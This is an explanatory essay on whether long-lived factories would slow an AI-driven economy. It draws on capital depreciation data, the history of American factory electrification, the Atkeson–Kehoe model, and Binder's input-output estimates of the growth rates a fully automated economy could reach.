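# Whether old buildings slow an AI-driven economy when new physical capital becomes cheap

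## What capital turnover is and when it can slow automation

Capital turnover is the replacement of buildings and machines as owners retire them. Most of an economy's capital stock, meaning all the buildings, machines and infrastructure in use at a given time, dates from years or decades ago, because factories, warehouses and power stations last a long time. Forecasters disagree about whether this slow turnover would delay automation if AI and robots could do nearly all physical work. Some expect the physical economy to automate only as fast as existing plant, which suits human workers, wears out. Others expect firms to build automated factories beside the old ones without waiting. Part of this disagreement is about economics and politics, but part is about how a stock grows and shrinks, which can be settled with arithmetic.

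### Structures, equipment and how they age

Economists divide physical capital into long-lived structures, such as factories, offices and pipelines, and shorter-lived equipment, such as lathes, trucks and computers. The depreciation rate is the share of its value that capital loses each year to wear, ageing and obsolescence. In the United States it is roughly 2 to 4% for structures and 10 to 20% for equipment.

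Depreciation rates vary a good deal within those ranges. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, estimates that factory buildings depreciate by 3.14% a year and last 31 years on average. Hospitals depreciate by 1.88% a year, and new houses for one to four families by only 1.14%, with a service life of 80 years. Industrial machinery depreciates by about 6 to 16% a year, depending on the industry. Machines in a metal smelter, for example, last about twice as long as machines in a car plant.

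The worry about slow turnover is mainly about buildings, because structures hold more value than equipment and lose it more slowly. BEA's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* lists private structures other than housing at $21.2 trillion at the end of 2024 and equipment at $9.3 trillion. BEA's *Current-Cost Depreciation of Fixed Assets* lists losses that year of about $600 billion for the structures and $1.27 trillion for equipment. Those losses work out to 2.8% of the structures' value and 13.7% of the equipment's. At 13.7% a year, half of today's equipment would be gone in about five years even if the economy did not grow.

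Old buildings can house new technology, though. A firm that wants a new process can build a new facility (a new-build) or change an existing one (a retrofit). Some steelmakers, for example, have retrofitted their electric arc furnaces. In an ordinary electric arc furnace, buckets drop scrap metal in from the top. A newer process feeds the scrap in continuously on a conveyor, through a tunnel where the furnace's exhaust gases heat it to between 400 and 600°C. According to the European Commission, this process can be added to most existing furnaces of the older kind, and more than half of the units using it in 2017 were retrofits. The age of buildings matters much more for what economists call embodied technology, which a firm can use only by installing new plant designed for it.

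Some new investment replaces worn-out capital, and some adds to the total stock. US private investment in 2024 was $5.26 trillion, according to DBnomics' copy of an official US table, *Gross and Net Domestic Investment by Major Type*. Of this, $3.99 trillion, or 76%, only offset depreciation. The remaining $1.27 trillion was net investment, which expands the stock. Net investment was almost the same in the first quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of $1.25 trillion, according to BEA's *Net domestic investment*.

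Replacement accounted for 43% of private investment in 1950 and nearly all of it in 2009, after the financial crisis. Some of the long rise probably comes from software, which firms write off within a few years, so the 76% should not be read as a figure for buildings. Still, it explains why people think of new plant as replacing old plant, which is mostly what happens in the present economy.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that the pattern exists because extra factories would be of little use today, with no workers to staff them. Binder concludes that the balance would shift towards expansion if machines could do the work.

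### How quickly the old share shrinks

Take a capital stock of size K on the day a new technology arrives. Suppose the whole stock grows at a rate g from then on, and owners retire the old capital at a rate d. After T years the total is K × exp(gT), where exp is the exponential function, and the surviving old capital is K × exp(−dT). Dividing the second quantity by the total gives the share of the stock that predates the change:

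old share after T years = exp(−(g + d)T)

This share falls to one half when (g + d)T reaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The results below assume that d is 3%, a reasonable round figure for factory buildings.

| Growth of the stock per year | Years until the old share halves | Old share after ten years | Old structures still standing after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 74% | 74% |
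| 2% | 14 | 61% | 74% |
| 20% | 3 | 10% | 74% |
| 60% | 1.1 | 0.2% | 74% |

The last column is the same in every row because growth does not remove old buildings. It makes them less important by adding new ones. At 60% growth a year this happens very fast, even though about three quarters of the old structures remain.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. The growth rates compound continuously, so 60% means the stock doubles about every fourteen months, and a decade at that rate would multiply it by 400. Growth also wouldn't reach its final rate immediately. For any growth path, the old share of the stock equals the fraction of old capital that survives divided by the factor by which the whole stock has grown. If the stock has tripled after ten years, the old share is 74% divided by three, or about a quarter.

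Using the 3% depreciation rate for d may understate how much old capacity remains in the first decade. A depreciation rate measures lost value, but d is the rate at which capacity disappears. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) treats these as related but different, and in its model assets lose value faster than they lose usefulness in their early years. A factory that has lost a third of its value may still produce nearly as much as it ever did. A constant rate is also a simplification, since it implies that some buildings disappear almost immediately while a few last more than a century.

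Other evidence points to a higher rate. The service lives behind BEA's rates for most business buildings come from US Treasury studies of the 1960s and 1970s. More recent resale prices in Canada and the United States suggest that structures lose about 6 to 8% of their value a year, once the owner's spending on improvements is counted as part of the investment. If d is 6%, the old share halves in about 12 years without growth, instead of the 23 in the table. At 60% growth, the halving time falls only from 1.10 years to 1.05.

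The lifetime of buildings strongly affects the share of the stock that is old when the economy grows slowly, but hardly affects it when the economy grows very fast. The same is true of the split of investment between replacement and expansion. In steady growth, replacement's share of investment is d/(g + d), where d is the fraction of the stock replaced each year and g is the stock's annual growth rate. If d is 3%, that share is 60% when the stock grows by 2% a year and about 5% when it grows by 60%.

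Lifetimes are also partly a choice. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Binder discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If capital doubles every year or two, what a building will produce in its thirtieth year is worth very little today, so there is little reason to pay for making it last that long.

The formula takes the growth rate g as given, so none of this shows that 20% or 60% growth is possible. Expanding today's US business structures and equipment by 60% a year while replacing what wears out would take about $20 trillion of new capital annually, at 2024 prices. All US business investment in 2024, including software and research, was about $4 trillion.

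### Three dates that are easy to confuse

People who argue about how long automation would take often have different endpoints in mind, which could be decades apart. They may mean when most output comes from new capacity, when the old capacity is gone, or when the places where people live and receive services have changed.

The old-share formula gives a rough estimate of when most output would come from new capacity, and the estimate depends mostly on the growth rate. It is rough because the formula measures capital rather than production. An automated plant that runs through the night may produce more per dollar of capital than an old plant with one or two shifts. If new capital were twice as productive as old, it would supply half of all output once it made up a third of the stock. At 2% growth and 3% retirement, that would take about 8 years, compared with 14 if old and new capital were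 equally productive. If the first automated plants work badly, as first plants often do, it would take longer.

How quickly the old capacity disappears depends on the retirement rate, d, and not on the growth rate, g. At a retirement rate of 3%, half of the old structures are gone after 23 years and nine tenths after about 77, whether the economy stagnates or doubles every year. They disappear sooner only if d rises, which happens when owners abandon plant that still works because running it is no longer profitable.

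Homes, hospitals and schools are likely to be slower still. If buildings were retired at BEA's depreciation rates, half of today's hospital buildings would remain after 37 years and half of the small houses after about 61. Rapid growth elsewhere would not necessarily reduce old buildings' share of the stock, since the g that matters for housing is the growth rate of the housing stock. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder describes, output consists of machinery, materials, energy and factories rather than consumer goods and services, and whether AI can replace doctors does not affect the growth rate. He adds that the same machines could build homes as easily as factories, and that robots could cook and clean for people. A robot can cook in an old kitchen, so daily life might change well before the buildings do. A country could plausibly get most of its steel and machine tools from new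 automated plants while most families still lived in the houses they live in now.

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the date when old factories are retired is separated from the date when new plant dominates production. If the capital stock grows at about 20% a year, new plant can dominate production within three years even if three quarters of today's factories are still standing in ten.

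### The positions and their common condition

The remaining disagreement is about g, what would limit it, and how much new technology needs new buildings. One position is that old factories delay new technology because firms get its full benefit only from plant designed around it, as happened when electric motors replaced steam, and are slow to give up plant that still earns money. A second is that automated capacity would be built alongside the old, so the pace would depend on how fast the economy can reproduce its own capital goods, a limit known as the maximum growth rate. A third is that land and other fixed inputs, whose total quantity investment cannot increase, would become the limit once machines and labour became cheap.

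The fast scenarios all assume full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do all the work that production needs. Being able to write software or prove theorems is not enough, because production also requires pouring concrete, wiring switchgear and clearing jammed conveyors. Binder argues that an AI able to do every job people now do remotely could also control robots, but he wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that level. If AI and robots fall far short of full automation, new factories will still need people, and the workforce cannot double in a year. The stock would then probably grow at closer to 2% a year than 20%, and at 2% the old buildings still make up half of the total after fourteen years.

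## The case that old factories delay new technology

People who expect old buildings to hold back automation usually point to the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, and factories began to run machines on electricity almost at once. Yet electric motors did not supply half the power in manufacturing until about 1919, and productivity did not grow quickly until the 1920s. Historians who studied the delay found that a motor did little for a factory designed around a steam engine. To get the full benefit, an owner needed a differently shaped building, but most owners already had a building that worked.

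Automation could follow the same course. If robots also need factories designed around them, they might be cheap for many years while most goods still come from factories laid out for people.

### From line shafts to unit drive

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. It turned line shafts, steel or iron rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran up through holes in the floors to the storeys above. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the whole network turned from morning to night however few machines were in use, and that the shafting alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

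The earliest electric factories kept nearly all of this. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor connected to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Electricity let the mill draw on a dam some distance upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each of several motors turns a short line shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could stop one department while the others ran, and a plant typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. Burning less coal saved little money, because fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production.

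Unit drive, which became the usual method during the 1920s, gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It generally cost more to install than group drive. Each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a plant needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. In return, owners gained control over the layout. They could place machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes anywhere in the plant, and add a department without rehanging any shafts.

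These gains were largest in a new building. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes single-storey factories in which materials moved in a line from machine to machine. The walls could be lighter because they no longer had to brace heavy overhead shafting. An owner could fit motors to the machines in an old four-storey mill, but materials would still have to move between floors.

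Retrofitting an old factory could still capture part of the benefit. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. Enthusiasts for electric power supplied much of this evidence, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

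### How long the change took

According to Devine, steam and water provided more than 95% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing before 1899. Electricity's share rose from about 5% in 1899 to 50% in 1919, and passed 75% by 1929.

| Year | Total power driving machinery (million horsepower) | Electric share | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Steam, water and other engines (million horsepower) |
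|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | just under 5% | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | just under 25% | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 33.7 | 9.5 |

The last column does not fit a simple story of replacement. The capacity of steam and water drive grew by almost half in the first decade and then held steady in the second. Electricity won its first half of the market almost entirely through growth, and only in the 1920s did firms remove old drive capacity on a large scale. (The table somewhat overstates electricity's share of the actual work in the later years, because unit drive needs so much motor capacity.)

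Productivity gains came late but were rapid. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, so a few industries cannot explain the change. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by about half in that decade.

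### How far old buildings explain the delay

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which attributes the slow pace of factory electrification to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). The owner of a steam-powered mill had already paid for it, so a new electric factory had to save enough in running costs to cover the price of a new building, and often it didn't.

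If this explanation is right, industries that were already building new plants should have electrified first. The evidence mostly supports this. According to an undated online summary of David's article, also titled *The Dynamo & the Computer*, the best electric factories first appeared in tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment, where demand was booming. Other industries adopted the new designs only as their old buildings wore out. Devine also found that electric utilities had more success with firms that were building new facilities, since few manufacturers would write off working equipment early. Some fast-growing firms adopted unit drive mainly because shafts made their plants hard to extend.

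The first users of electric motors had other reasons for adopting them, such as cleanliness and steady speed, which Devine says mattered in clothing, textiles and printing. In 1889, printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of all motor capacity in manufacturing. Most of these early motors were in factories of the old kind, so they do not count against David's point about redesigned plants.

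The growth of manufacturing raises a stronger objection. In the productivity figures that Devine reproduces, manufacturers' capital was 3.2 times as large in 1919 as in 1899. By the reasoning behind the old-share formula, capital from before 1899 could have made up less than a third of the 1919 total, even if owners had retired none of it. Yet 47% of the power still came from steam, water and other engines, whose total capacity had risen by more than 4 million horsepower. Firms must have kept installing the old kind of drive for years after the alternative appeared. Some were probably extending existing mills, where keeping the same system was easiest, and that part of the delay can fairly be attributed to old plant. But the long life of steam-age buildings cannot explain all of it.

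Electricity was one thing new factories lacked. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in manufacturing ran on power that factories generated themselves, so a firm that wanted motors often had to build a power plant too. By 1919, utilities supplied the power for 57% of motor capacity. David and Wright date the real momentum from 1914–17, when utilities' inflation-adjusted prices fell substantially. Suitable machines were also scarce. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines for unit drive, and machines designed for it were probably not in wide use until after the First World War.

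David (1990) describes how architects and engineers also needed time to work out the new layouts for many kinds of factory in many places. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he lists new plant alongside new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind, and says that changing all of these together typically takes decades.

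These authors give buildings different weights. David's 1990 article makes serviceable old plant the main cause of the slow start. David and Wright agree about the years before 1920, but they attribute the boom that followed to a combination of cheap power, a favourable climate for investment and the end of mass immigration from Europe. After that immigration ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Devine mentions the reluctance to scrap equipment only briefly and gives much more space to utilities, machine design and the slow discovery of what electricity was good for. The economist Richard Langlois moves further away from the buildings explanation. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he suggests that the productivity growth of the 1920s owed more to America's tolerance of creative destruction than to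 electrification or any other single technology.

Britain's experience also suggests that old buildings were not the only limit on how fast factories electrified. Britain was late to build large regional power networks, and most of its national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Once cheap power was available, British factories electrified faster than American ones had, and they caught up by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright think this is because a later adopter can use a technology whose problems others have already solved. If the lifetime of factory buildings had been the main limit, Britain would probably have taken about as long as the United States.

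### A model in which expertise causes the delay

Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, turned the historians' account into a mathematical model, to see whether it could produce a delay of the right length. Each plant in the model makes output according to the formula

output = z × A^(1−ν) × F(k, l)^ν

Here k is the plant's capital, l is its labour, and F is a standard production function. The term z is the productivity that all plants share, and A is the plant's own productivity. The number ν, which Atkeson and Kehoe set at 0.85, determines how quickly returns diminish as a plant gets bigger.

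The technology is embodied, so a plant is tied to the design it opened with. A new plant's A starts at the level of the best design then available. A then changes at random each year but tends to improve while the plant is young, which represents learning. Adopting a newer design requires closing the plant and starting another, which destroys everything learned at the old one.

Each year the owner compares closing, which is worth zero, with staying open:

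value of staying open = this year's return − the manager's pay + discounted expected value next year

Managers can leave to start new plants. As new designs improve, existing plants have to pay managers more to keep them, and weak plants close.

Atkeson and Kehoe set the model's learning process to match US data from 1988 on employment, hiring and job losses in factories of different ages. In those data, a group of new plants employs a growing share of the workforce for about twenty years. The simulated economy begins with output per hour growing at 1.6% a year, the actual rate in manufacturing from 1869 to 1899. In 1869 everyone in the model learns that designs will improve faster from then on, enough to eventually raise growth to 3.3% a year, the actual rate from 1949 to 1969.

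The simulated transition is about as slow as the real one. In the model, plants with designs from 1869 or later take 45 years to produce half of all output, while electricity took 50 years from 1869 to provide half of mechanical power. The rise from 5% to 50% takes 19 years in the model and took about 20 in reality. Growth from 1899 to 1929 is 2.4% a year in the model and was 2.6% in reality.

The match is less impressive than it looks because Atkeson and Kehoe set the starting and final growth rates themselves, so it tests only the timing of the change between them. They also treat every plant built from 1869 onwards as electric, although factories first used electric motors in about 1883, and steam and water power kept growing until at least 1909.

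Their most useful results come from changing the assumptions.

| Version of the model | Years until new technology supplies half of output | Growth of output per hour in the first 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 45 | 1.6% |
| Returns diminish more slowly (ν = 0.9) | 57 | 1.6% |
| Old plants start with no extra expertise | 27 | 3.2% |
| Existing plants can use the new technology | 25 | 3.2% |
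| Growth starts at 3.3% and rises to 5% | 14 | 4.1% |

The long delay in growth depends on two conditions. The technology must require new plants, and old plants must have more expertise, relative to the designs available, than plants will have once designs are changing quickly. If either condition is missing, growth reaches almost its full new rate within the first thirty years, which is what Atkeson and Kehoe mean by an "almost immediate" transition. Even then, the technology takes 25 to 27 years to account for half of output.

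Accumulated expertise delays new technology because the new designs are at first only slightly better than the old ones. At the beginning of the transition, plants' expertise adds 78% more to productivity than it will in the faster-changing economy. Based on the model's two growth rates and capital share, the quicker stream of designs gains only about 1.4% a year on the old trend, so it takes about 43 years to gain 78%. This rough calculation suggests why the delay lasts for decades. It also suggests that a large, sudden improvement would spread faster, though none of the runs includes one. For example, a new factory with no wages to pay might be worth building at once, even if the old plant had decades of experience.

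The model has no long-lasting buildings in the sense relevant here, because capital moves freely between plants every year. When a plant closes, its capital is used elsewhere, so the delay comes entirely from lost knowledge. The model therefore supports the claim that old factories can slow a new technology, but not the claim that the pace depends on how long their buildings last.

### Applying the argument to AI

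In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They cite electrification, in which firms had to redesign their factories and reorganise work by trial and error, so their argument depends mostly on organisation and learning and very little on the age of buildings. They also expect many people to work at directing and supervising AI. Their forecast is therefore about a world without full automation, and someone could accept it while still expecting rapid change if machines could do all the work. Pethokoukis, who applied David's analogy to ChatGPT in January 2023, also stresses the time that businesses and workers need to learn.

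The durability of capital is central to a more recent model in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026). The model uses figures for advanced economies and divides capital into specialised AI hardware and everything else. The hardware becomes obsolete quickly, so after a disturbance, half the gap between its stock and its long-run level closes in about seven quarters. Conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. This fits the common intuition that computing can expand quickly while factories follow slowly. But the decade describes adjustment in economies like today's, not how long automated factories would take to outproduce old ones if robots could build them.

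Atkeson and Kehoe doubted that their numbers applied to information technology. They could not tell whether computers required new plants, a new organisational structure, or something else, and they had no data on how long the learning took. They also pointed out that technology had been changing quickly for decades, so firms should have had less expertise in old technology to protect. This reasoning underlies the last row of the table, where new technology reaches half of output in 14 years. David and Wright also warned that one could not predict the course of computing from that of electrification.

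Whether AI would meet the embodiment condition depends partly on the kind of robots used. Existing plants could adopt a robot that stands where a worker stood, uses the same tools and walks down the same aisles, and most of the expertise built up there would still apply. A plant with no aisles, where machines pass parts directly to one another, would have to be built from scratch. The early electric factories suggest that firms would do both, making modest gains from retrofits first and larger gains later from new designs.

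AI could also weaken the expertise condition by shortening the time that new plants need to learn. In the 1988 data behind the model, this learning takes about two decades. Much of it is finding and fixing problems, and software that controls one plant could pass its solutions to the next. An owner who closed an old plant could then reach the same performance at a new one sooner, and might lose none of the old plant's knowledge if AI had already recorded how it worked. Some learning would remain slow, because a furnace or a chemical reactor has quirks that appear only when it runs, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a test that takes a week. AI would also help old plants, and if it improved their performance as much as that of new ones, owners would have less reason to close them.

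Full automation would also invalidate Atkeson and Kehoe's assumption that the number of managers is fixed. In their model, each manager either runs one plant or spends a year planning another, so a new plant can open only when a manager leaves an old one. The assumption was reasonable for the period, since the number of US factories grew by only 0.5% a year between 1904 and 1947, while output per factory grew by nearly 3%. The number of workers is also fixed, so old and new plants compete for them. If AI could manage plants and robots could staff them, a firm could open a new factory without closing an old one, and the expertise in the old factory would no longer be a reason to delay the new one.

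## The case that automated capacity is added beside the old

If new plants did not have to take workers from old ones, the pace of automation would depend on how quickly automated plants and their suppliers could build more plants like themselves. In 2026 Damon Binder estimated from official data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

### Why factories do not multiply today

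The economist Robin Hanson writes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The number of workers grows much more slowly, so economies have to grow mainly through innovation.

A standard formula from growth theory gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that output depends on capital K and labour L as follows:

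output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

A stands for technology, and the exponents roughly match the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and adds another 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out capital also doubles. Eventually replacement absorbs all investment, and growth stops unless technology improves.

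If robots do the work and their number rises in step with the rest of the capital stock, labour and output both double whenever capital does. Economists call this an AK model, because output equals a constant (A) times capital (K). The hundredth factory adds as much output as the first, and the economy can keep growing exponentially without any new ideas.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy describes a similar feedback loop in history. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output led to more people, who then produced more output. This loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Full automation would restore it, with robots in place of the extra people.

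### How Binder calculates the maximum growth rate

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast an economy could expand if AI and robots did all the work and all output went into further expansion. The whole supply chain has to grow together, because robots need motors, motor factories need copper wire and machine tools, and all of these industries need electricity. A calculation for robot factories alone would therefore give a figure that is far too high.

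Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, describe that supply chain. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the 2017 tables, which divide the American economy into about 400 industries.

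If we ignore foreign trade, everything an economy produces has one of four uses:

output = inputs used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + household consumption

Let x be the list of every industry's annual output. Three tables of numbers then describe what production requires. For each dollar of an industry's annual output, they give:

- **A**, the dollars of each good that the industry uses up, such as the steel in a car
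- **D**, the dollars of each good that it needs each year to replace worn-out capital
- **B**, the dollars of each good that it holds as capital, such as lathes and buildings

The input-output tables provide A, while official estimates of each industry's capital stock and depreciation provide B and D. Binder sets household consumption to zero, so everything left after production and replacement becomes new capital. If all industries grow at the same rate g, the new capital they need each year is g times the capital they already have. The accounts therefore balance when

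x − Ax − Dx = g × Bx

The left side is the surplus available for expansion, and the right side is the capital that expansion requires. The maximum growth rate is the only value of g that balances the equation with every industry producing something. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. The solution also gives the required size of each industry relative to the others.

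The equation is easier to follow for an economy with a single industry. Suppose that producing $100 of output a year requires $75 of machines and buildings, uses up $50 of materials and energy, and wears out $5 of equipment. That leaves $45 of output for new capital, so the stock can grow by 45/75, or 60%, a year.

A rate like this seems less strange when one compares US output with US capital. In 2024 the country produced about $29 trillion of goods and services, while its business structures and equipment were worth about $30 trillion. If Americans could turn all their output into structures and equipment, the stock would almost double in a year. They can't, because much of that output is haircuts, surgery and restaurant meals. In the fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery would produce 37% of output instead of less than 6%. Moving to that mix of industries would take several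 years.

### The rates and what they depend on

The growth rate depends on how many hours a week plants run and on the cost of the machines that replace workers. Binder gives these results for the United States, with doubling times in brackets:

| Use of plant | Free labour | Expected robot and computing costs | Costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 61% (1.1 years) | 56% (1.2 years) | 33% (2.1 years) |
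| Full production within existing shifts | 77% (0.9 years) | 72% (1.0 years) | 42% (1.7 years) |
| Emergency: day and night, with normal stoppages | 85% (0.8 years) | 79% (0.9 years) | 46% (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, with no stoppages | 138% (0.5 years) | 126% (0.55 years) | 69% (1.0 years) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. Robots could do maintenance and change tools faster than people, but some equipment would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. Running machines for longer might also wear them out sooner. If all depreciation rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower.

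The expected costs are based on a humanoid robot whose body costs $30,000, a plausible price for a machine with parts similar to a car's. If the robot worked around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Its computation would run in a data centre. Binder uses Carlsmith's (2020) estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The central estimate implies that one current server could replace more than a hundred workers.

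In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth from 79% to 46% a year with emergency use of plant, and raises the doubling time from under eleven months to about eighteen. This is a larger effect than he suggests when he writes that such an increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, so the main conclusion holds.

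The estimate of computing costs could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten, though. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing as the central estimate, each server would replace only one or two people and would take years to pay for itself. Binder answers that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls quickly, so even if the first human-level systems were no cheaper than people, equally capable ones would cost a fraction as much within a year.

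Allowing for more expensive raw materials and construction time lowers the central growth estimates to 59% a year with emergency use and 95% a year with plants running every hour. Consumption slows growth further. An economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months. Input-output tables from other rich countries give similar results.

These estimates are probably too low in some respects, because they assume the production methods of 2017, which firms designed around human workers, and no new technology apart from automation. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder points out that human workers also add to industry's own costs. A mining company that buys lunch for its staff, for example, would not have that expense with robots.

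Other assumptions may make the estimates too high. The calculation assumes that industry can produce every input, so it leaves out fixed inputs such as land. It also assumes that each industry would need the same inputs per dollar of output after an enormous change in scale. Leontief's steel forecast is some evidence that these ratios are stable over five years of ordinary growth, but here machinery's share of output would have to rise sixteenfold.

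### How an automated sector could outgrow the old economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right industries in the right proportions. At first there would be very few automated plants, and the existing economy would have to build them. A simple model shows how long the automated sector would take to grow as large as the economy that built it.

Let Y be the annual output of the existing economy, which stays constant. Investors put a share s of this output into a separate automated sector each year. The automated sector, whose capital is K, also reinvests everything it produces, which would make it grow at a rate g on its own. Its capital therefore increases each year by

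dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts with no capital, then after T years it has

K = (sY/g) × (exp(gT) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of annual output requires k dollars of capital, this happens when K equals kY. Solving for T gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the United States k is about 3. Investment in structures, equipment and housing is about 13% of GDP, which is a rough upper limit for s. With g at 60%, gk/s is 13.8 and the logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7, so output doubles in about four and a half years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, doubling takes about twelve and a half.

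| Share of existing output invested | g = 30% | g = 60% | g = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 4% | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 8.8 years |

Cutting the investment share from 13% to 0.1% delays the doubling by only eight years, because the automated sector soon finances most of its own expansion. The next doubling is much quicker than the first, and takes less than two years with 13% invested and g at 60%.

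Automated capacity can grow without anyone demolishing or abandoning an old building. When total output doubles, the old economy is still producing as much as it did on the first day.

If investors diverted all US private investment, as in the 13% case, existing plant would decay and Y would fall, because about three quarters of that investment only replaces capital that wears out. They could avoid this by diverting only net investment, about 4% of GDP, but doubling would then take 6.4 years.

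Setting k at 3 is cautious. A sector that grows by 60% a year from its own output must produce at least 60 cents a year for every dollar of capital, so its k can be no higher than 1.7. At that value, doubling takes 3.6 years with 13% invested and 11.5 years with 0.1%. But the model makes the early years look too easy, because it treats all output as interchangeable, as if restaurant meals could be used as machine tools, and assumes that the first automated plants work as well as later ones.

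### Estimates from factories and robots

Davidson and Hadshar reach a doubling time of about a year by two other methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They ask how quickly robots could multiply if physical technology stayed the same but AI could control machines as well as people control their bodies.

One estimate of how long physical capital would take to double starts from American manufacturing. In 2022 manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce value equal to that of their capital. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build and labour accounts for roughly half the cost of producing capital. They then shorten it because automated factories could run day and night and AI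 management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They arrive at a year or less. The gain from AI management lowers the estimate most, and it is mainly a judgement.

The two-year starting point also suggests that Hanson's estimate of a few weeks to a few months is too fast for manufacturing as a whole. It may be more accurate for a factory that can buy materials, parts and power from outside, but a doubling economy has to double its suppliers too.

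The other route starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night under expert control might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in about five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast, because today's cost of making a robot includes only a small charge for the factory. A manufacturer might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would have only about a year to recover that cost before it needed the next factory, so the charge would be ten times higher. Building factories faster than usual would also cost more. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. It falls back to a year or less if AI can replace the engineers and managers whose pay may account for half the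 cost of a robot.

Their conclusion is less definite than these figures suggest. The main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years while demand was strong, although people did much of the work.

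The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and another researcher, Constantin Arnscheidt, for suggesting the manufacturing comparison. Arnscheidt also did much of the early work on the project behind Binder's calculation. The humanoid estimate is more independent, but Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight.

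### If some work still needs people

All of these estimates assume full automation, and some tasks may prove much harder to automate than others. Binder replies that a few such tasks would not matter much at first, because people freed from other work could do them. Suppose machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks. If everyone moves to the twentieth, production can grow 20-fold before there are too few workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

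More generally, if people must still do a fraction h of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/h. The argument is strong when h is 5%, but much weaker when h is 50%, because output could only double. It also assumes that the people who become available can do the remaining work. If the last task were adjusting the machines that make advanced chips, millions of former warehouse workers might not be much help, at least until they had trained.

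Still, new plant could overtake old even if automation were incomplete. If people had to do a fifth of the work, output could grow fivefold before labour ran short. Old capacity would then provide only a fifth of the total, even if every old factory were still running.

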